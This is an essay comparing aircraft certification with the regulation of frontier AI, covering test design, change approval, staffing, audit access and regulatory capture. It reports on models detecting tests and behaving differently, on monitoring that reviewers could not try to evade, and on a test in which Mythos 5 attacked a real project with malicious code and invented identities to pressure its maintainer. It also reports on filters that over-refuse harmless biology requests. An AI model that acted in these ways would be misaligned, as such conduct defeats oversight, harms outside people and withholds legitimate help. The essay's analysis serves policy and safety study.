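Aviation also faces deliberate attacks, and it has handled them mostly outside the type certificate. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, governments screened passengers more strictly and airlines strengthened cockpit doors. Security staff assume that attackers will adapt, so they keep changing their methods rather than relying on a single approval for the life of the aircraft. An AI regulator could treat misuse the same way, by requiring companies to watch for new methods of attack, fix weaknesses quickly and hire people to attack their models.

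AI companies have an advantage here, because when customers use a model over the internet, the company can look for suspicious requests, close accounts and change its filters within hours. It loses that advantage if it publishes the weights, since anybody can then run the model privately and remove the safeguards. The aviation standards offer little help with this. The first edition of ED-324 leaves out information security, and its committee is writing a separate report on the subject.

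Russell proposes building the checks into hardware. Chips would run software only if it came with proof that it met certain safety rules, much as a web browser checks a site's certificate. Factories for advanced chips cost hundreds of billions of dollars, so attackers couldn't easily make their own chips. But someone would first have to prove mathematically that a large model will never do a forbidden thing, and Russell's bird story illustrates how far anyone is from being able to do that.

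Tests can also mislead when no attacker is involved. A wing bends the same way whether or not it is being tested, but some AI models can detect signs of a test, such as an artificial scenario or a suspiciously convenient temptation, and behave differently as a result. A good result then shows how the model behaves when it has detected a test, while testers want to know how it behaves when it hasn't.

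Car regulators have also dealt with a product that behaved differently when tested. Volkswagen programmed millions of diesel cars to recognize an official emissions test and switch their pollution controls fully on. Researchers uncovered the fraud by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads, and it became public in 2015. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the cheating code on purpose, whereas a model may learn during training to tell tests from ordinary use without anyone intending it. Similar remedies are available for models. Testers can make their scenarios harder to distinguish from real work, and companies can monitor what models do after release. Neither is as good as a test that a product can't recognize, but monitoring would at least let regulators see when test results no longer matched behavior in use.

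### When one failure is too many

Aviation's rules came from accidents that were terrible but limited. After the 737 MAX crashes, investigators had wreckage and recordings to study, and the industry was still able to act on what they found. Even the one-in-a-billion limit was based on past accidents, and the FAA has kept it because of the accident record since then.

A regulator can set a safety target for AI as it does for aircraft, but can't check it the same way. Russell suggested that tolerance should depend on the harm. He said it might be acceptable for a model to impersonate a human once a month, but the chance of human extinction should be perhaps one in 100 million a year. The extinction figure is a reasonable target, but no accident record could show whether a company had met it, and an extinction would leave nobody to raise the standard.

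Amodei concedes that the comparison with aviation may not last. His essay calls airplanes, cars and drugs the best analogy "at least at the current stage." The most powerful systems may at some point, perhaps soon, look "less like airplanes or automobiles and more like weaponizable nuclear materials." They would then threaten humanity as a whole, and he thinks governments might need more aggressive measures than the ones he proposes. He gives severe biological risks as an example, because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders. A company can repair a software flaw within days of learning of it, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer.

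Governments certify airplanes as safe and let companies sell them, but they guard enriched uranium, track every shipment, and decide who may hold it. If AI systems came to resemble uranium, regulators would mainly have to decide who should have access to them, and a certificate showing that a system had passed its tests would be irrelevant.

Amodei argues against adopting such measures now, saying it was similarly hard in 2024 to design the rules he favors today. This is a fair warning against badly aimed laws, but it is less reassuring about waiting, because responding to dangers as they emerge works only if the first serious one is survivable.

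The strongest reply is that people can learn from failures that never become disasters. Aviation's reporting systems exist for this reason, and AI testers can go further than pilots by deliberately provoking failures. For example, they can give a model in a sealed system a fake opportunity to steal its own weights and study what it does. But the model may behave differently if it realizes it is being tested, and testers can't learn from a sealed system how millions of users, or other AI systems, would have reacted to what the model did.

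### What AI regulators could still borrow

Some of the methods used to obtain a type certificate don't depend on physics. Engineers adopted them because complicated machines fail in ways their designers overlook, and that is at least as true of AI.

Fault analysis starts from a disaster and works backward through everything that would have to go wrong to cause it. For an AI model to help a terrorist make a pathogen, it would have to contain the necessary knowledge, its training to refuse would have to fail, the company's filter would have to miss the answer, and the terrorist would have to be able to carry out the instructions. A company that writes out this chain can see which steps it has evidence about and which it has only assumed, even without a precise probability for any step.

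The search for shared causes is especially useful because companies may build the filter from the same model it is supposed to check, or train both on the same data. In the earlier example, two independent safeguards let through one harmful request in 10,000. If one in ten of the requests that fool the model also fools the filter for the same reason, about one in 1,000 gets through. An AI regulator could immediately adopt the FAA's rule that failures count as one unless the applicant shows they are independent.

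AI companies could also adopt aviation's record-keeping. EASA wants developers to be able to trace a finished network back through its training to the original data, and to prove that the version on the aircraft is the version they tested. The same records for AI models would let an investigator work out when a fault entered a model, and would prevent a company from testing one version and selling another. But the records describe what the company did, and even a complete set doesn't prove that the model is safe.

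Independent checks matter because outsiders can question a developer's assumptions without understanding every line of code. With MCAS, people who worked for Boeing had assumed that pilots would react in time. EASA applies a related principle to the tools that aviation companies use. A tool needs approval if people rely on its output unchecked, but may not if somebody independently verifies everything it produces.

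A mechanic might use a neural network to mark possible cracks on X-ray images of a wing. If an inspector studies every image, it matters little how the network works. But if the inspector studies only the marked images, the aircraft will fly with any crack the network misses, so there must be much stronger evidence that the network is reliable. The same test would sort many uses of AI by how much they depend on trusting the model. It has to account for how people really behave, though, because an inspector who has agreed with the network ten thousand times in a row may no longer be checking it. EASA warns that operators may trust a system too much and that simply putting a human "in the loop" is not enough.

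## Could a regulator keep up with AI companies?

Independent checks and good records take time, and the people doing the checks have to understand the product. Aviation regulators usually get years to examine a new airliner, and the FAA has more than a thousand specialists for the job. An AI regulator would have to work in the months between model releases, with far fewer experts.

### Years against months

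The FAA took from January 2012 to March 2017 to certify the first 737 MAX. The larger 777X has taken much longer. Boeing launched it in November 2013 and planned the first delivery for 2020, according to Up in the Sky's *Lufthansa blijft maar wachten op nieuw vliegtuig* (2026). The FAA had still not approved it at the beginning of December 2026. The table tracks Boeing's unfinished airliners and Anthropic's models through most of 2026.

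| 2026 | Anthropic's models | Boeing's airliners |
|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 | MAX 7, MAX 10 and 777X all awaiting approval |
| April | Mythos Preview, for selected organizations only | No change |
| June | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | The FAA's head expects 777X approval to slip to early 2027 |
| Mid-July to October | Opus 5, then Opus 5.5 | The FAA approves the MAX 7 and MAX 10; Boeing announces another 777X delay |

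Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). Companies also use stronger models internally that don't appear on any public list (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

Aircraft certification used to be faster. The Boeing 747 first flew in February 1969 and was certified by the end of the year. The original 777 took ten months from first flight to approval in 1994 and 1995, and the first 737 MAX took a little over a year. The 777X first flew in January 2020 and still hasn't been certified. These periods leave out the years of design work before first flight, but they cover the part that regulators watch most closely. The physics of flight didn't change in between, so it doesn't explain the slowdown.

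Up in the Sky's *Boeing-CEO over 777X* (2026) attributes the 777X delays to technical problems, extra certification requirements and closer FAA supervision after Boeing's earlier failures. In August 2024, for example, engineers found cracks in a part that attaches the engines to the wings, and Boeing stopped test flights for months. *Boeing meldet neue Verzögerungen bei der 777X*, on the German site airliners.de, reports that in September 2026 Boeing's chief executive blamed a further delay on the engines, which were still awaiting approval. By November, Aviation Week's *Where Is The Boeing 777X?* was forecasting another delay.

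So certification takes years partly because of the rules and how strictly the FAA now applies them, and partly because planes are slow to test. A manufacturer has to build test planes, fly them in bad weather, and repair whatever breaks, while AI testers can copy a model a thousand times and run the copies overnight. If slow testing were the only cause, AI certification could be just as rigorous and take weeks, and the contrast between five years and two months would not be an argument against it. But an AI regulator that copied the rules would face the same delay if the rules were the only cause.

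The answer is probably mixed for AI too, because some tests need people. To find out whether a model helps amateurs with dangerous biology, researchers compare how volunteers do with and without it, which can take months. The company and the regulator then have to agree on what the results mean, and computers can't speed that up much.

Product lifespan also matters. Boeing has sold versions of the 737 since the 1960s, so five years of certification is short compared with the time it expects to earn money from a design. A five-year review of an AI model would end long after customers had stopped using it. The regulator would have to finish its review in weeks or approve something that lasts longer than a model.

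### Approving a change

Aircraft makers would have a similar problem if they had to certify a plane from scratch after every change. The FAA avoids this by sorting changes by their effects. A change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on characteristics such as weight, balance, strength, reliability or handling. A new reading light would normally be minor. The manufacturer can approve minor changes using a method the FAA has already accepted. Any other change is major, so the manufacturer has to show that the altered plane complies with regulations, and the FAA then amends the type certificate. Another company that wants to modify the plane, perhaps to turn it into a freighter, can get a supplemental certificate. A manufacturer needs a new certificate only when a change is so extensive that the FAA would have to reexamine almost the whole aircraft.

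Amended designs must in principle meet the safety standards in force when the manufacturer applies for the change. But the FAA accepts older standards if the change isn't significant, if it doesn't affect the part of the plane in question, or if a newer standard would add little safety or be impractical. The FAA first issued the 737's certificate in 1967, and after many amendments it now covers the MAX 10.

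Reviewing just the changed parts of an aircraft saves work only if engineers know what the changes don't affect. The 737 MAX's bigger engines didn't affect its seats, but they led Boeing to add MCAS, flight-control software whose safety depended on how pilots reacted. An international panel of regulators that reviewed the MAX for the FAA in 2019 recommended judging changes by their effect on the whole aircraft instead of part by part.

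Changes to an AI model are even harder to isolate. Developers can replace the filter that screens a model's answers and test the new filter separately, but further training adjusts weights throughout the network. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that training a version of GPT-4o to write insecure code also led it to give malicious advice on subjects unrelated to code. A regulator who sorted updates by their apparent scope would probably have classified this update as minor.

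DO-330 is the aviation standard for the tools engineers use to produce and check flight software. It requires the applicant to determine whether a change, whatever its size, affects what people rely on the tool to prove. As Zietsman explains, a tool keeps its approval if nothing about it or its use has changed. If engineers move it to a new computing environment, they must show that the new environment is equivalent. If the tool itself changes, they must work out which of the old evidence still holds and replace the rest. Zietsman doesn't think such requirements can work for AI models, whose answers vary even when the input is the same, and would instead apply them to the written instructions that govern a model. An AI regulator could still borrow the starting assumption that old test results don't count for a new version until the company shows why they should.

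According to Zietsman, the US Food and Drug Administration handles AI medical devices that change often by having the maker set out in advance which kinds of changes it may make and what performance would require it to apply again. A frontier developer might similarly agree with a regulator that it could update a model every week as long as its scores on tests for weapons knowledge and hacking stayed below fixed levels. This would suit routine updates but would help less with a new model, whose abilities the plan might not anticipate.

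Audit findings could also expire. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks. It proposes that each conclusion state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those conditions are no longer met. A new release or a serious incident would trigger a fresh review, and auditors would periodically examine things that change more slowly, such as a company's safety culture.

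METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and their risks, has reached a similar view from experience. For the danger of models pursuing aims their developers didn't intend, its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) calls periodic assessment of a whole company "much more promising" than the usual assessment of one model when it goes on sale. Assessing the company is more like the FAA's supervision of a factory or an airline than its type certification of an aircraft design. It also covers models that a company uses but never sells.

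### What delay buys

Some people want regulation precisely because it would slow releases. Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped invent a key technique behind ChatGPT, thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and risk management to stop when it matters more. In lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if companies build the technology as fast and as easily as they can. There is no track record to check that estimate against, but even if the true chance is a tenth as high, a few months' delay is a small loss by comparison.

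Anthropic has tried delaying a release, according to Amodei's reply to a critic, reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The company had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. In the meantime, selected partners used them for defense. Amodei says that many companies secured their systems before such models became widely available, and that Anthropic probably sacrificed much of a lead of several months. He was defending his company's record, and no one can count the attacks that didn't happen. Still, it is easy to see how the delay would help, because the people who had to fix the flaws got to see them first.

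Amodei's answer also shows the drawbacks of caution. Anthropic's biology filters block so many harmless requests that scientists joke about them, and competitors advertise their own more permissive models. Researchers either lose useful answers or switch to a company with weaker safeguards. Amodei believes that a company at the frontier has far more influence over the rest of the industry. If he is right, falling behind would also hurt safety. This theory is convenient for a company that wants to lead, but it may be true.

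A common rule would remove much of this penalty. Boeing doesn't lose American sales to a manufacturer that skips certification, because no airline could carry passengers on such a plane. AI companies would have less protection, because a foreign developer that faced no review could still sell over the internet or publish its model's weights for anyone to download. Each month that review delayed its competitors would give that developer time to catch up.

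A review can delay customers without slowing development. Suppose a company finishes a model every two months and a regulator takes three months to review each one before release. If the company can work on the next model during the review, customers get every model three months late, but they still get one every two months. If the company can't start on the next model until the review ends, customers get a new one only every five months. Amodei's proposal to wait before using a powerful model to help build its successor is more like the second arrangement. The first arrangement gives defenders time and delays the benefits. It would do little about the danger Christiano describes, since the company could keep using each new model itself, and the gap between what companies have and what the public has seen would widen.

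### How many experts, and whose?

The FAA employs about 45,000 people, most of whom run or maintain the air traffic control system. Roughly 1,500 work on certifying aircraft, including engineers, inspectors and test pilots. The agency also has a small group of chief scientific advisers in fields such as metal fatigue and, more recently, machine learning.

The FAA doesn't have the resources to check every detail of an airliner, so it relies on manufacturers' employees to do some of the checking. An FAA official told The New York Times that by 2018 Boeing was certifying 96% of its own work. About 1,500 Boeing employees acted on the agency's behalf, supervised by an FAA office with fewer than 50 staff. The MCAS hazard rating passed review under this arrangement.

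The agency and the industry also hire from each other. Bryan Bedford, who heads the FAA, used to run Republic Airways, a regional airline. Ali Bahrami managed the FAA's certification of airliners, left in 2013 to work for the manufacturers' trade association, and returned in 2017 to lead the agency's safety branch. If the FAA refused to hire from the industry, it would have trouble finding people who had designed an airliner.

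Expert regulators can also be short of money. On the afternoon of November 13, 2026, the FAA stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours. It was only the second national ground stop since September 11, 2001, according to Texas Public Radio's *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* (2026). About 1,000 connection attempts every four or five seconds had overwhelmed older equipment on the network that carries radar and radio data, disrupting 17 of the 22 centers that control high-altitude traffic. Military Aerospace's *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide* reported that the roughly 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely, but airlines canceled about 12,500 flights that day, not all of them because of the stoppage.

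The secretary of transportation, Sean Duffy, then asked for $50 billion to modernize air traffic control, up from $30 billion, according to The Vanguard USA's *FAA Traces Nationwide Ground Stop to New Routers* (2026). Old equipment made the failure worse, so the request has some basis, but the trouble started during an upgrade. Bedford told Congress on December 1 that a contractor, L3Harris, had failed once to install a router at an Arkansas site, and that a technician went ahead with a second attempt despite difficulties. "We had a bad installation," he said, as quoted in Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026). L3Harris blamed incompatible routers. Duffy asked for an audit of the FAA's supervision of the company, which more money alone would not have improved.

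The government bodies that test AI are tiny by comparison. The table lists them with the FAA and METR. The staff figures for the two institutes are approximate and date from 2025 and early 2026.

| Body | Specialists | What it can see | Can it stop a product? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA aircraft certification | About 1,500 | Designs, factories and test flights, by law | Yes |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | A few dozen | What companies agree to show | No |
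| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 | What companies agree to show | No |
| METR's team at Anthropic | 6 | Most internal systems, by agreement | No |

The British institute has had about £66 million a year to spend, and CAISI around $10 million. This funding pays for expertise but has not brought legal powers. Even so, the British institute can get much more access to models than customers do. In July 2026, it tested Mythos 5 with the safeguards switched off, asking the model to retrieve protected information from a simulated network. When its first attempts failed, the model unsuccessfully attacked a real software project, submitting malicious code and inventing identities to pressure the project's maintainer.

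Kumari reports that when Anthropic replayed the test from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 started the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. A government team with privileged access found a dangerous tendency that ordinary use of the safeguarded product might never have revealed. The team also let the model loose on a stranger's project, the kind of accident a young testing agency can expect.

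People move between AI companies and governments, as they do between airlines and their regulators. Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and was head of safety at the American center from 2024 to 2026. He still advises the center, and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee, which governs safety across OpenAI. He is among the people best qualified for either job, but holding both raises a conflict of interest that an airline regulator would recognize.

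A rough calculation suggests that a regulator would need about 45 specialists to keep up with AI companies. If five companies each released a model every two months and each review took three months, seven or eight reviews would be under way at any time (5 × 3 ÷ 2 = 7.5). With six people on each, that comes to 45 specialists, which is probably more than CAISI has but a small fraction of the FAA's staff. The bigger obstacle would be hiring people who could find a flaw that the companies' own researchers had missed, especially on the salaries Mukunda worries about.

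### What METR could and could not establish

METR's reviews of Anthropic show how much an outside reviewer's conclusions depend on access. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues at length that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. The argument makes eight claims, including that the models probably lack strong hidden abilities and that monitoring would probably catch the more serious kinds of misbehavior. The report also lists its own weaknesses, including the possibility that models recognize tests more often than the company believes.

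In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight." Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact passages but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions at Anthropic's request.

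Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause catastrophic harm. They gave much less credit to safeguards and training, called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples in the internal version that were missing from the public one led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have assumed.

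By reading the documents, the reviewers could therefore find out which part of the argument the conclusion depended on. This was valuable because reassurance based on a model's limited abilities stops being justified as models improve. But the reviewers couldn't establish whether the monitoring worked, because they had no chance to try to evade it. The FAA would be in the same position if it read Boeing's safety analysis but never sent a test pilot to fly the plane.

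METR had much better access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR received internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. It again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold set by Anthropic. It also estimated that the company's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Probably no one could have reached that estimate from the published report.

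Anthropic redacted a good deal of this second piece of work. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's findings harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drove the speedup would show rivals how to go faster. If he is right, the public has to trust METR's judgment on the most sensitive points, much as passengers trust inspectors who have seen design data that Boeing keeps secret.

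Both reviews were late, covering models as of July 15 but coming out 97 and 113 days afterward. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* notes that Opus 5 came out after July 15. Opus 5.5 also came out after that date. If progress has doubled in speed, a three-month-old review misses as much as a six-month-old review did before.

Reviewers without legal powers can still change a company's mind. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion, and METR expected the company to revise the public version. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can no longer veto METR's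 findings. It can only demand narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom, and those at the lowest of three access levels need permission to publish.

"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, in comments collected by Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He pointed out that big banks, whose examiners Anthropic had cited as a model, get whole teams using procedures developed over decades. Krell's company sells security services, so he has some commercial interest in larger audits, but he is right that six people have to choose what to read.

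### Who would the regulator serve?

Economists call it regulatory capture when an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. George Stigler, a free-market economist, argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. Gabriel Kolko, a left-wing historian, had made a related argument about the railroads in the 1960s. Either could have cited the Civil Aeronautics Board, which turned away all 79 companies that applied to start an airline.

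Critics on the right fear that big AI companies will help write rules only they can afford and then choose sympathetic inspectors. Blaze Media's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026) attacks METR on these grounds. It notes that METR grew out of an organization led by Christiano, Amodei's former housemate and colleague, and that METR's chief executive had close ties to the effective altruism movement as a student. The article is a polemic that treats acquaintance as proof of corruption. Experts cited in a Reuters report carried by CNA had a similar but more measured concern, that AI companies choose their own reviewers. METR is funded by donations and takes no fees, but it does accept access and free use of the models, and a company could withdraw both.

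On the left, people worry more that the industry will get weak rules and a friendly agency to enforce them. The *Los Angeles Times* columnist who doubted that AI companies wanted any rules they hadn't designed was making this complaint, and the 737 MAX is evidence for it. On October 5, 2018, the president signed a law Boeing had lobbied for that pushed the FAA to delegate more to manufacturers. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed 24 days later. The law came too late to affect the FAA's approval of the plane, but it shows that Boeing was pressing for less direct FAA oversight.

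Defenders of the aviation model can reply that flying became extremely safe even though airliner manufacturing is about as concentrated as an industry can be and manufacturers have always helped regulate it. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks industry involvement makes safety rules worthless, but it does little to rebut Stigler's argument that industries use regulation to keep out competitors. Boeing and Airbus now build nearly all the world's large airliners, and the C919, a Chinese rival that China certified in 2022, still lacks American and European approval. Certification is only partly to blame, because developing an airliner is so expensive that few companies would try it under any rules. The AI industry is younger, and a costly license might determine which companies can compete at a much earlier stage.

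*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors disclose their financial ties, wait before moving to or from the companies they audit, and answer to an "auditor of auditors" whose standards the government approves. These ideas are sensible, though several of the paper's contributors work for METR and other organizations that would do the auditing.

Aviation is also protected by foreign regulators who can act on their own, though nobody designed the system for that purpose. In March 2019, China, Britain and the European Union all grounded the MAX before the FAA did. Their regulators had never delegated anything to Boeing under American law and could look at two similar crashes without defending an earlier decision. The European Union's AI Office has legal powers it could use in this way. Britain's AI institute has more testing experience than most, but it would have to rely on persuasion.
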